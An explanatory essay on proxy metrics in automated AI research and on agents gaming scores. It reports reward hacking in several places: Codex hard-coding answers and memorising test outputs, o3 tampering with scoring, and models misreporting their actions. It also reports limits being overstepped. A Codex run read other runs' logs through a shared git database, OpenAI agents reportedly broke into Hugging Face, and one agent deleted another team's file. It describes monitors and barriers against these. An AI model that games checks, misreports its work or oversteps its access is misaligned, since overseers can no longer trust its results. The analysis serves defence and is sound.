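Openly available models with the same pretraining loss can differ in ability. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026), Ivanov used pretraining loss and release date to predict the scores of 19 reasoning models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Together, loss and release date explained 90% of the variation in scores. Of two models with the same loss, the one released a year later scored about 6.9 points higher. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that improvement did not come from lower loss. Measuring the loss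 on ordinary web text instead of code made little difference, which weakens the objection about code, at least for these models.

Pachocki is right that loss tracks capability across generations of models, but an agent can still go wrong by trusting it on a single edit. The formula for regressional error helps explain how both can be true. Suppose that loss typically misjudges a model's capability score by 3 points. Across several generations, true capability might have a standard deviation of 15 points, and then 96% of a lead in the predicted score is real. Among an agent's small edits, true capability might vary by only half a point, and then less than 3% of the lead is real. The actual share for edits should be higher, because two versions of one program have most of their quirks in common, and these cancel in a comparison. But an edit that changes the tokenizer or the mix of training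 text brings new quirks, and across Schaeffer and Koyejo's 85 tokenizers, bits per byte correlated only weakly with task scores.

A model with lower pretraining loss can even perform worse after later training. Pretraining for longer normally reduces the loss, but *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer et al., 2025) showed that it can also make a model more sensitive to changes in its parameters. After the same kind of fine-tuning, a one-billion-parameter model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several benchmarks than a version of the same model pretrained on 2.3 trillion. An agent that judges pretraining by validation loss alone would choose the longer run. It could avoid this mistake by fine-tuning a few candidates and scoring the results.

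### Gains that disappear in longer or larger runs

Agents usually test their edits on short runs of small models, because full-sized runs cost too much. This makes the short run a proxy as well. Suppose two training programs reach the following bits per byte after h hours (the formulas are invented):

- **Program A:** 0.90 + 0.20 ÷ √h
- **Program B:** 0.92 + 0.15 ÷ √h

After five minutes, A is at 1.59 and B at 1.44, so B looks far better. After six and a quarter hours they are level, and after a day A leads by 0.941 to 0.951. The agent would have to run both programs for longer, or at least notice that B's lead shrinks as the runs get longer. More validation text or more seeds wouldn't help.

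Model size can have a similar effect. Karpathy's nanochat originally processed about half a million tokens between adjustments to the model, a batch size chosen on depth-12 models. A depth-26 model trained better with a million, and the change cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 5%. An agent experimenting only at depth 12 would have had no reason to try the larger batch.

Failures like this are common enough that nanochat's leaderboard accepts an improvement only if it works across model depths. The 20 changes that autoresearch carried from depth 12 to depth 24 show that small-scale gains can transfer, at least as a group. Testing the kept edits at three sizes is a precaution that takes little compute. A gain that shrinks from 0.004 bits per byte at depth 8 to 0.003 at depth 12 and 0.001 at depth 16 can't be relied on at depth 24, while a steady gain is much more likely to hold.

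### Why nanochat asks for two numbers

To enter nanochat's leaderboard, a model must score above GPT-2's 0.2565 on CORE, an average over 22 evaluations of tasks such as answering multiple-choice questions. Participants must also report validation loss, in bits per byte, although no particular loss is required. Three entries from early 2026 show why both are useful:

| Entry | Training time | Bits per byte (lower is better) | CORE (higher is better) |
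|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 24 | 3.04 hours | 0.74833 | 0.2585 |
| Depth 26, less precise arithmetic | 2.91 hours | 0.74504 | 0.2578 |
| The same with larger batches | 2.76 hours | 0.74645 | 0.2602 |

The second entry has the best loss and the worst CORE score. A contest decided by loss would have ranked it first.

Participants want to claim that their model is as capable as GPT-2, and CORE measures this more directly than loss does. Comparing the models by loss would also be unfair to GPT-2, because OpenAI trained it on different text, and part of any difference in loss would only reflect whose training text was more like the validation text. But CORE is noisy, so the differences in the table may be partly chance. Loss is steadier because it averages over a huge number of predictions. If an entry barely passes the CORE threshold and its loss is clearly worse than that of earlier entries, the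 organisers have good reason to suspect luck.

### Training on cases that resemble the test

Measures of a model's behaviour can fail in the same way as measures of its ability. Anthropic tests its Claude models in fictional dilemmas, where a model pursuing some goal has the opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried several kinds of training to make Claude Sonnet 4 do this less often:

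| Additional training | Tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in dilemmas like the test's | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the model explaining its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

An agent using this rate as its score would have seen no difference between the last two rows. They did differ on a broader automated audit, where the model trained on advice did best. In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only has to reason about it well, so the examples look quite unlike the test. A model trained on them probably can't do well by learning to recognise the test's typical plot.

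Anthropic trained a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on invented dilemmas similar to those in the test. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The two models also differ in other ways, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence. Kutasov and colleagues think training directly on such cases is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. An audit is also a proxy, but it covers more behaviour than the test, and nobody had used it to build the training examples.

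Choosing a different kind of example wasn't enough by itself. Claude had also rewritten each answer in the advice data to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's published account of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate went back up to 19%.

### When to stop

The company can't measure everything it cares about after every edit, and some of it can't be measured by a program at all. But it can check a few things often enough to notice when the score stops being a good guide:

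1. Before the search starts, list what the score leaves out. For accuracy, the list might include which mistakes cost the most, how mail changes from month to month, how long the filter takes, and whether one department's mail suffers more than the rest.
2. Pick two or three items that would make the company reject a filter and that a program can measure.
3. Measure them on the original filter, with a few different seeds to see how much they vary.
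4. Measure them again at intervals, such as every 25 edits, without showing the agent the results.
5. Stop when one of them gets clearly worse while the score improves.

The company might choose a set of 500 genuine invoices and the accuracy on last month's mail. An invented search could go like this:

| Edits tried | Validation accuracy | Invoices blocked, out of 500 | Accuracy on last month's mail |
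|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.6% | 10 | 97.0% |
| 25 | 98.1% | 8 | 97.6% |
| 50 | 98.4% | 9 | 97.8% |
| 75 | 98.6% | 21 | 97.7% |

The rise from 8 blocked invoices to 9 could easily be chance, but the rise from 9 to 21 probably reflects a real difference. If the newer filter blocks the same 9 invoices and 12 others, the older one is right on all 12 invoices where they disagree, which would happen about once in 4,000 such comparisons if the filters were equally good. The company should still retrain the newer filter with another seed, in case this one was unlucky.

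Frequent checks bring false alarms. Running two checks at each of three intervals makes six checks in total. If each has a 5% risk of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 26%. At a 1% risk each, it falls to about 6%. A stricter threshold will miss small declines, so it suits checks where only a large decline would matter.

The agent must not see the results of these checks, because it could start choosing edits that improve them. The results would then be part of the score and less useful as an independent warning. A person who restarts the search after every bad result until the checks look good is also selecting on them.

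After the alarm at edit 75, the company goes back to the filter from edit 50 and looks at what changed. It might count each blocked invoice as ten mistakes, or reject any edit that blocks more than a fixed number of invoices. The agent can then continue from edit 50 with the new score. Blocked invoices are now part of what the agent is trying to improve, so the company needs a new check to replace them.

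## Stopping the agent from gaming the score

Suppose the spam-filter agent finds the file with the answers for the 1,000 validation messages and writes a program that looks each one up. Validation accuracy rises to 100%, but the company has no better filter than before. This is **gaming the score**, or raising the measured score in ways that do not serve the goal. Researchers also call it reward hacking or specification gaming. It counts as gaming whatever the agent intended and whether or not anyone had told it not to.

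Even rare gaming matters, because an edit loop keeps the edits that score highest. If seven edits in 700 game the score, the agent will probably keep those seven and build on them.

### Four routes to a false score

| Route | In the spam filter's case | What the designer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising the scored examples | The program contains answers to particular validation messages | Hide the answers, and judge the final filter on other messages |
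| Learning from failure reports | A report lists each mistake with the right answer, and the agent copies the answers into the program | Leave the answers out |
| Altering or misreporting the evaluation | The agent changes how the score is computed, or logs a false number | Compute the score where the agent can't reach it |
| Using information left by other runs | The agent finds an earlier run's solution or notes | Start every run from a clean copy |

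The company can completely prevent the agent from learning validation labels through the failure report, because it decides what the report contains. Leaving out the correct labels isn't enough when there are only two possible answers, because if the report lists a message that the filter wrongly called spam, the agent knows the message is genuine. It is safer to return only a score for the validation messages, as AIRA2 did when it hid the labels, and let the agent study individual mistakes on the training messages.

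An agent gains nothing by misreporting its score if the company computes the score itself. Protecting the scoring file from edits is not enough. In autoresearch, the agent's own program trains the model and then calls the protected scoring code, so the agent still controls everything around that code. Running the scoring in a separate process, as AIRA2 does, gives better protection.

Such a barrier works only if the agent can't break through it. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

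Memorisation is harder to rule out because the agent has to see the training messages. The company can't prevent it, but can make it useless by choosing and testing filters on other messages. But Bertran and colleagues' agents trained on validation answers they could see, and even hidden answers can leak through the scores or the agent's pretraining.

NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a task with information beyond what the evaluator intended and what would be available in the realistic setting. This definition helps to separate gaming from legitimate knowledge. The filter may use a list of known fraudsters' addresses, because the list would still be available next month. The answers to 1,000 old messages would not help with new mail.

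Some shortcuts look like ordinary modelling. If the same senders appear in the training and validation messages but next month's spam comes from new addresses, a filter that remembers who sent spam will score well in validation and do poorly on next month's messages. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) planted shortcuts of this sort in three artificial prediction tasks. The agents could not edit the scoring program, and a hidden dataset lacked the shortcuts. On average across seven agents, AI judges classified 57.1% of the runs as gaming.

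The scoring program worked correctly in these runs, and the weakness was in how the data was split. Putting all of a sender's messages on the same side of the split would remove the sender shortcut, but the company has to think of doing this.

### The Quran recitation study

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* describes a real project in which most of these routes turned up by accident. The project involves a bot that helps people memorise the Quran. A commercial speech recogniser turns each recording into text, often with mistakes. A program must then detect which verses the person recited and split the text between them, or reject the recording if it isn't a recitation. The score is the sum of the error rates for detection, splitting and rejection, so zero is perfect. A program that rejects everything scores 2.0.

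In the first study, Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.8) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5) each made three runs. Every run started from the same empty program and was limited to 30 edits or an hour. The agents could not change the scoring program, but it scored them on the same 258 recordings they were working with, and after each edit it printed the correct verse numbers for every mistake.

Claude's programs averaged 0.078 and Codex's 0.007, where lower is better. All six runs found the same general algorithm, which standardises the spelling, uses short sequences of words to find the right chapter, and then aligns the text with the verses. After 13 edits, Codex's scores were only modestly better, at 0.026 to 0.044 against Claude's 0.062 to 0.088. Claude stopped at about that point and explicitly refused to add special cases for single recordings. Codex continued, adding special cases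 for many of the remaining mistakes. One of its programs recognised a particular garbled transcript and returned the verse number for it.

Verse numbers in this dataset have six digits, so the researchers measured the hard-coding by counting the different six-digit numbers in each final program. Codex's three programs contained 39, 19 and 41, and Claude's contained none. The count may include a few legitimate constants, such as the number of a chapter's first verse, but it doesn't require judging the agents' motives.

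For the second study, the researchers made four changes:

- They set aside 107 recordings as a held-out test set and gave the agents the other 151.
- They removed the right answers from the failure report.
- They told both agents about the test set, and that memorised answers would not transfer to it.
- They ran each agent in a fresh copy of the project with no trace of earlier runs.

The hard-coded answers disappeared from all three of Codex's programs.

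| Run | Edits tried | Score on visible recordings | Held-out detection and splitting | Held-out rejection error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | 12 | 0.044 | 0.080 | 0 |
| Claude 2 | 7 | 0.098 | 0.153 | 0 |
| Claude 3 | 8 | 0.066 | 0.131 | 0 |
| Codex 1 | 20 | 0.008 | 0.087 | 0 |
| Codex 2 | 8 | 0.045 | 0.088 | 0.5 |
| Codex 3 | 22 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0 |

Codex averaged 0.085 on detection and splitting in the held-out recordings, and Claude averaged 0.121. The researchers had expected the opposite after seeing Codex memorise so much. The Codex run that stopped after eight edits did about as well on this part as the one that made 20, so the extra tuning on visible recordings apparently helped little but did no harm.

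Codex did worse on the full score, at 0.251 against 0.121, because its second program accepted a recording that was not a recitation. The test set contained only two such recordings, so this one mistake added 0.5.

### How much rests on one recording

Before the second study, the researchers predicted in writing that Codex's scores would worsen far more than Claude's on the held-out recordings. They counted the prediction as confirmed because the average gap was 0.231 for Codex and 0.052 for Claude. But without the missed rejection, Codex's gap would have been about 0.065, so nearly all of the difference between the two agents comes from a single recording.

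The same thing happens in the comparison with the bot's old program, which people built by hand over several months. The old program scored 0.760 on the held-out recordings, and the best agent-written program scored 0.079, almost ten times better. But the old program had also missed one of the two rejections. On detection and splitting alone, it scored about 0.26, so the new program is still roughly three times better. The new program now runs in the bot. Its score probably overstates its performance a little, because the researchers used the held-out results to choose it.

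Codex's lead over Claude on detection and splitting is uncertain too. Claude's best run beat two of Codex's three, and if the agents were equally good, Codex would still rank at least this far ahead in about one in five sets of six runs. The hard-coding in the first study is stronger evidence, because it appeared in every Codex run and no Claude run, and anyone can repeat the count. But it comes from particular versions of two products on one task. The researchers point out that two earlier benchmarks, EvilGenie and SpecBench (covered in the next section), had already shown that both Claude Code and Codex hard-code answers under some conditions.

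The second study also does not show which of the four changes stopped the memorising. In its conclusion, the paper credits "one paragraph of disclosure", but its more careful detailed analysis attributes the result to all four together. I would be surprised if disclosure caused most of the improvement, given how agents respond to instructions elsewhere.

Hiding the right answers left the agent nothing to memorise, and the held-out test meant that memorising would not have helped it anyway. Six more runs that changed only the disclosure would help to separate these explanations.

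### Five rules and the incidents behind them

The researchers drew five rules from the things that went wrong:

1. Hold out data for the final evaluation, and have people score the finished program on it. In the first study, the score could not distinguish a better algorithm from a longer list of memorised answers.
2. Keep the right answers out of the feedback. Codex's late edits hard-coded the verse numbers that the failure report had printed.
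3. Isolate runs by construction instead of by instruction. In an early attempt at the second study, a Codex run had its own working folder but shared the project's git database with other runs. It used the database to read the first study's logs and the unfinished solution of a Claude run. The researchers discarded the run and started again with separate copies.
4. Check the agent's own tools for places where it can store information. Claude runs twice saved advice for "future runs on this repo" in the product's long-term memory. The advice never reached another run, but only because the researchers never reused a folder path.
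5. Report the parts of a score separately, and write down predictions beforehand. The total hid the fact that one missed rejection accounted for Codex's deficit, and the written predictions made it clear that the result had surprised the researchers.

The second rule allows a report to show inputs and predictions. This is safe when the answer could be any of thousands of verses, but not when the spam filter has only two possible answers.

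In their notes, Claude and Codex both flagged the same visible recording as probably mislabelled, and both declined to fit it. The researchers checked the recording and confirmed that it was mislabelled.

### When agents copy from a shared log

Teams of agents often share a log on purpose, so the company can't always isolate them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested what happens when such a log contains a gamed solution. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. They could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, but their instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test.

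When agents worked alone, 7% broke this rule. In teams with a shared record, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to break it, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that saw those cheats in the record went on to cheat.

An edit loop's log has the same weakness, because later agents can read the discarded edits in it. If the company catches an edit that games the score, it should move the code and its description to where only staff can see them. Handing the work to a new agent also seems to help. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time when they continued in the same conversation. New agents given only the notes of a predecessor that had seen one cheated 39% of the time. Without an accepted cheat, the rate was 32% in both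 setups.

These rates probably overstate the risk in an ordinary edit loop, where honest work can improve the score. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

### How often agents game their scores

In early 2025, METR tested OpenAI's o3 model and detected attempts to game the score in roughly 1% of all task attempts (OpenAI, 2025). The rate varied by task. On one research-engineering task, where the goal was to speed up a calculation, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs.

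That October, METR (2025) published a collection of 10,919 records of agents at work, including 103 in which an agent gamed a task without being prompted to. These counts can't be used to estimate how often agents game tasks, because METR searched for suspicious cases. The collection was meant for testing monitors, which are language models that read an agent's work and flag gaming. The best monitors caught 80–90% of the gamed runs while wrongly flagging 5% of the honest ones.

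Suppose a monitor did equally well on single edits, and 7 of an agent's 700 edits gamed the score. The monitor would catch about six of them and also flag about 35 honest edits. A reviewer would have to read about 41 edits to find the six, which is manageable, and could start with the ones the agent kept.

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan began publishing comparable figures for newer models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. InternetUA reports 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

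Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than false scores. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a file that another team was still using. The low rates are encouraging, but the risk adds up over many tasks. An agent with a 0.8% chance of cheating on each of 100 independent tasks would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once.

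A low rate could also mean that a model has become better at hiding its misbehaviour. For this reason, METR warns in a statement quoted by The Decoder, much less visible misbehaviour in future models could be a reason for more concern. Gray Swan's figures show no sign of this, but a test that relies on detection can't rule it out.

Gaming depends on both the model and the task, so a company also can't solve the problem by choosing a brand with a good record. Claude hard-coded nothing in the Quran study, but an older version, Claude Opus 4.6, had the highest rate of gaming among the seven agents in the experiments of Prasad and colleagues, at 76.1%.

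### Is it gaming if the agent followed its instructions?

Codex arguably did nothing wrong in the first Quran study. It was told to keep any edit that improved the score, and hard-coded answers did. The researchers accept that nothing in the instructions forbade this. A human programmer would probably have realised that the bot must also handle new recordings, and Claude evidently inferred something similar, but the instructions did not state this requirement.

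The objection is a good reason not to call the agent dishonest, but it doesn't make the memorised answers any more useful, so the company has the same problem whether or not the agent is to blame.

It also applies more to some of the experiments than to others. In half of their runs, Prasad and colleagues told the agents to improve the public score without mentioning whether the improvement should carry over to new data. An agent that used a shortcut in the training data was arguably following those instructions. By contrast, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts behaviour as cheating only if a model goes outside the task's stated scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models in the institute's cybersecurity tests did so.

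When Prasad and colleagues explicitly warned agents against shortcuts that game the score, the average rate of gaming fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8. The small average drop suggests that misunderstanding isn't the main cause of gaming, since clear instructions should then have nearly eliminated it. In most of the gamed runs, the agents had themselves named the shortcut or questioned the method.

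Instructions worked better in *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), which tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The strictest instructions listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. The warning may have helped more here because looking up a published solution is easy to name and forbid, whereas a statistical shortcut can pass for good modelling.

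So the company should tell the agent that the filter must work on next month's mail and that using the validation answers is forbidden. This takes little effort, and a later violation could then not be a reasonable reading of the task. But the company should also keep the answers out of the agent's reach rather than rely on the instruction. A barrier works however the agent interprets its task, and 8.5% is far too high a rate for a loop that makes hundreds of edits and keeps the best scores.

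Barriers have the opposite weakness, because they block only the routes that somebody thought of. The Quran researchers had not realized that the agent could find answers in the git database. An instruction to use only the supplied recordings would have prohibited this without mentioning the database, and a reviewer could then have identified the breach from the log. The company should not rely on the agent to admit a breach. When the British institute asked models afterwards about what they had done, the models said it was wrong less than half the time.

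## How test suites compare with numerical metrics

Most of the agents described so far used a number, such as validation loss, as feedback. Agents working on ordinary software more often use a test suite, and many tasks use both. Suppose the company asks an agent to speed up the routine that sorts inboxes by date in its mail program. Eight tests check that the routine still sorts correctly, and a timer measures how long it takes to sort 1,000 sample inboxes.

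### Speeding up a sorting routine

The agent's log might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Edit | Tests passed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (a simple sorting method) | 8 of 8 | 120 ms |
| 1 | Switch to merge sort | 8 of 8 | 35 ms |
| 2 | Switch to quicksort | 7 of 8 | 28 ms |
| 3 | Merge sort, with a simpler method for short lists | 8 of 8 | 31.0 ms |
| 4 | Swap the order of two comparisons | 8 of 8 | 30.8 ms |
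| 5 | Store each sorted inbox and reuse it | 8 of 8 | 2 ms |

Edit 2 is faster than edit 1, but the usual forms of quicksort can reorder messages with the same date, and one of the tests fails if this happens. The agent sees which test failed and on which messages, so it knows what to repair. If it had only the timer, it would have kept edit 2. The original routine already passed all eight tests, so without the timer the agent would have had no reason to change anything.

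Sorting a long list involves sorting many short pieces of it. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (2023) describes a search for programs that sort these short pieces correctly and are fast when actually run.

Suppose an agent edits a routine and saves 0.2 ms per run. If repeated timings of the same version vary by 0.5 ms, the agent can't tell from one timing of each version whether the edit made the routine faster. The tests don't show this either, because both versions pass. The agent has to run and time each version repeatedly. *FasterPy* (2025), a system that speeds up Python code, runs each test case several times and averages the last three timings.

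Edit 5 exploits the timer by storing results. To get a steady average, the timer runs the routine on the same 1,000 inboxes several times, so after the first pass the routine only has to look up its stored results. Users would hardly notice a difference, because real inboxes keep changing. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) found the same weakness when they attacked the scoring program for *Multi-step SWE*, their benchmark of long programming projects. Storing results made an encryption function appear 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for their genuine reference solution. They now change the inputs on every timed call.

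### What each kind of feedback is good for

| | Test suite | Numerical metric |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent learns from an edit | Which requirement failed | How far a total moved |
| Small gains | Invisible unless a test changes between pass and fail | Visible if they are larger than the noise |
| Noise | Little, if the program always does the same thing | Seeds, the choice of examples, the speed of the machine |
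| Cost of one check | Often seconds, though people must write the tests first | From milliseconds for a timer to hours for a training run, plus repeats |
| Finishing point | Every test passes | Usually none |
| Meaning of a perfect score | The program works in the tested cases | Often a leak or a bug |
| Typical failure | Untested cases, especially combinations of features | Gains from luck, from particular examples, or in the wrong quantity |

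A failed test is easier to act on than a worse overall score, but the details that help an agent fix its program can also reveal the answer. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems with a testing script that printed the input, the program's output and the correct output whenever a test failed. An agent can use this information to find a bug, or just as easily to hard-code the answer, as Codex did in the Quran study.

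Tests are less noisy only if the program itself behaves consistently. The sorting routine gives the same output every time it gets the same list, but 20 of the 51 tasks for the robot-controlling agent described earlier changed between pass and fail without any edit.

A test can also be consistently wrong, and running it again won't reveal that. According to Zeng, Liu and Lin, OpenAI had people review a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, and the reviewers flagged 61.1% of those tasks because the tests might reject valid solutions.

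One bad test does more harm than one bad label. If staff mislabel one of the 1,000 validation messages, a correct filter's measured accuracy drops by 0.1 percentage points, which the agent can ignore. But if one of the eight sorting tests is wrong, a correct routine will fail it, and the agent can pass all eight only by deliberately writing an incorrect routine.

Nine of the 154 problems used by Gabor and colleagues had tests that rejected some correct answers or broke the problem's own rules. OpenAI's Codex hard-coded answers on four of these nine and on only one of the other 145. Anthropic's Claude Code did so on three of the nine and three of the other 145. Nine problems are too few for a precise rate, but both agents hard-coded answers much more often when the tests were flawed.

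### When the agent thinks it has finished

An agent can stop once its test suite passes, which saves work if the tests are thorough but makes it stop too early if they aren't. In *Multi-step SWE*, nine models worked on 69 projects, each a chain of 5 to 15 requested steps with at least two hours allowed per step. The agents could see some public tests, but hidden tests decided the result in most projects. Only 12% of the failed steps came close to running out of time. In 52% of the failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem.

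One agent writing a program to lay out web pages passed all the public tests but got the size of "floats" (boxes that text flows around) wrong. The public tests included two on floats, while the hidden tests included 22. Zeng, Liu and Lin note that agents' own tests often have the same weakness, because an agent that misreads the requirements writes tests that confirm its misreading.

A timer doesn't show when a program is fast enough, so the agent or the company must decide. In the 18 projects about speed, 94.3% of the attempted steps gave correct output, and the typical correct one ran 3.7 times as fast as before. Of the steps that failed, 88.2% gave correct output but ran slower than the reference solution. An agent that had only tests would have considered most of these failed steps finished.

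Loss has no useful finishing point either, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A loss of zero would probably be the result of a mistake, like the false perfect score in the Kaggle competition.

### Chosen cases and random samples

Tests and metrics both check only a sample of what the program will have to do. A metric usually averages over many examples that resemble future ones, while a test suite contains a limited number of cases that somebody thought of.

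Even a sensible set of test cases can miss a serious bug. Gabor and colleagues recount that GenProg, an early program that used evolutionary search to write code, returned an empty list when asked to sort a list. The test only checked that the output was in order, so the empty list passed.

Combinations are harder to cover. Suppose the company's users can list messages oldest first or newest first, and messages with the same date should always keep their original order. One test lists messages with different dates, newest first. Another lists messages with the same date, oldest first. A routine that always sorts oldest first, and then reverses the whole list if the user wants newest first, passes both tests. But the reversal also flips messages with the same date, so a user who asks for newest first gets those in the wrong order.

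A program with 20 features has 190 pairs of features and 1,140 groups of three. Nobody writes tests for all of these combinations. Many can't fail in an interesting way, but it is hard to know in advance which can.

A large random sample of real use would probably expose this bug. If 2% of requests involve that combination, about 20 of 1,000 random requests will fail, and accuracy will be 98% instead of 100%. But if one request in 10,000 contains a message without a date, a random sample of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of including one. A test written for a missing date checks that case after every edit.

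Random samples also let the company put an upper limit on a routine's failure rate. If a finished routine handles 59 random requests correctly, the company can be 95% confident that it fails on no more than about 5% of requests, because a routine with a higher failure rate would rarely pass all 59. This conclusion doesn't follow if a programmer picked the cases, or if the agent used them to correct its work, even if they were originally chosen at random.

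Numerical metrics lose this advantage when their examples are few or unusual. In *LLM-Powered Code Analysis and Optimization for Gaussian Splatting Kernels* (2025), a language model searched for faster code to draw three-dimensional scenes. The best program was 68% faster than the original during the search, but only 38% faster on average on other scenes.

### Thirty programs and their hidden tests

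Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how much a good result on single-feature tests can overstate the quality of a program. Their 30 tasks range from a parser for a common data format, about 1,500 lines long in the reference version, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. Each task works like this:

1. The agent receives a written specification, some unfinished starter code and a set of visible tests, 59 on average. Each visible test checks one feature.
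2. It edits the program and runs the visible tests, over many rounds.
3. The researchers score the result on hidden tests, 93 on average, which mostly combine the same features.

For a database, one visible test might join two tables, another might group rows and a third might filter the groups. A hidden test does all three in one query. For every task, the researchers had a reference program that passed all the tests, so passing them all is possible.

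The study tested Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source agent run with several models, in about 2,000 runs. The searches used AIDE, autoresearch's best-so-far rule or a linear chain. Most combinations of agent and search scored close to 100% on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely.

The validation-test gap was larger for larger programs. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th percentile, the gap that only a tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 percentage points (28 in the abstract) for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000 lines.

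The trend is plausible, because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of features. But length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the gap (R² = 0.21), which is too little to predict the gap for a particular program. There are only 30 tasks, and repeated runs on one task don't add new program lengths. Most of the shortest programs are also in Python and none of the longest are, so some of the apparent effect of length could come from the difficulty of writing C.

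Zhao and colleagues work for Weco AI, which developed AIDE, and three of them also wrote the AIDE paper. Their results do not consistently favour it. With Codex, AIDE had the best hidden score of the three strategies, but with OpenCode it had the largest gap. Claude Code had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points with all three strategies.

Longer searches did not reliably close the gap. An agent with more steps can build a better program, but it can also add separate fixes for individual visible tests. For some agents, the largest gaps grew as the search went on.

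### The compiler that memorised its tests

The most extreme case came from an AIDE search in which Codex had to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for the processor. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and recorded their outputs. It then wrote 2,900 lines of code that recognised each test program and produced the recorded output. This code passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

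Earlier in the same search, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines:

| | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine compiler | 53% | 43% |
| Memorised outputs | 97% | 0% |

AIDE selected programs only by their visible score, so it chose the memorised version, which scored higher. A person comparing the two programs would have seen the problem quickly. A few hidden tests, used only for the final choice, would have been enough to choose correctly here.

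The genuine compiler also shows a problem with counting passed tests. It was about half finished, and completing it would probably have taken many edits that each added a few points. The lookup table gained 44 points but left almost nothing worth building on.

### Does a large gap mean that the agent gamed the tests?

Zhao and colleagues call this difference the "reward hacking gap". The name fits the memorised compiler, but other evidence in their paper suggests that most of the gap has a more ordinary cause.

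The paper reports that deliberate exploits were rare in the programs inspected. The more common problem was that an agent had written each feature separately. In one database, the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from a joined table. The program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The paper says this was not deliberate. Grouping and joining each worked separately, and a programmer could repair the connection between them, so the agent had made real but incomplete progress.

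Less capable models had larger gaps, although they scored about as well on the visible tests. They may have been more willing to cheat, or less able to design a large program. Some gap is also likely because tests that combine features are harder to pass. If three features each work 95% of the time and fail independently, a test that needs all three will pass about 86% of the time.

The strongest evidence comes from a compiler that Nicholas Carlini built at Anthropic with teams of Claude agents. The agents worked with a different set of over 900 test programs, so they could not have gamed SpecBench's visible tests. On SpecBench, the compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points.

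Almost all of that gap came from one kind of hidden test, which gives the compiler an invalid program and checks that it reports an error. The compiler accepted most of these programs. Its developers' tests had checked that valid programs ran correctly, but not that invalid ones failed to compile. This is better described as a requirement that the tests left out, though Zhao and colleagues treat it as further evidence of reward hacking. Carlini, writing on Anthropic's engineering blog, had warned that the tests must be "nearly perfect, otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem".

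A small gap can also mislead. A program that passes no tests has a gap of zero, and Zhao and colleagues report compilers like this. The company should therefore judge a program by its hidden score and use the gap only to see how much the visible score overstated the program's performance.

How the company should respond to a broken database depends on the cause. If the agent memorised the tests, the company can hide the answers and reject the program. If the agent couldn't make the features work together, hiding the answers won't help. The company might instead need a stronger model, a better starting design, or tests that show the agent where the combinations fail.

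### When adding tests helps

Zhao and colleagues tried the last of these. They kept the hidden tests the same but gave agents additional visible tests that combined features, and later a third set about as difficult as the hidden tests.

When the agents could see tests of combinations, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler task, and hardly changed on several others. Zhao and colleagues suggest that more tests help an agent that could solve the problem but had no feedback about it, and help less if the agent can't make the parts work together. More tests of closely connected code may even give the agent conflicting requirements.

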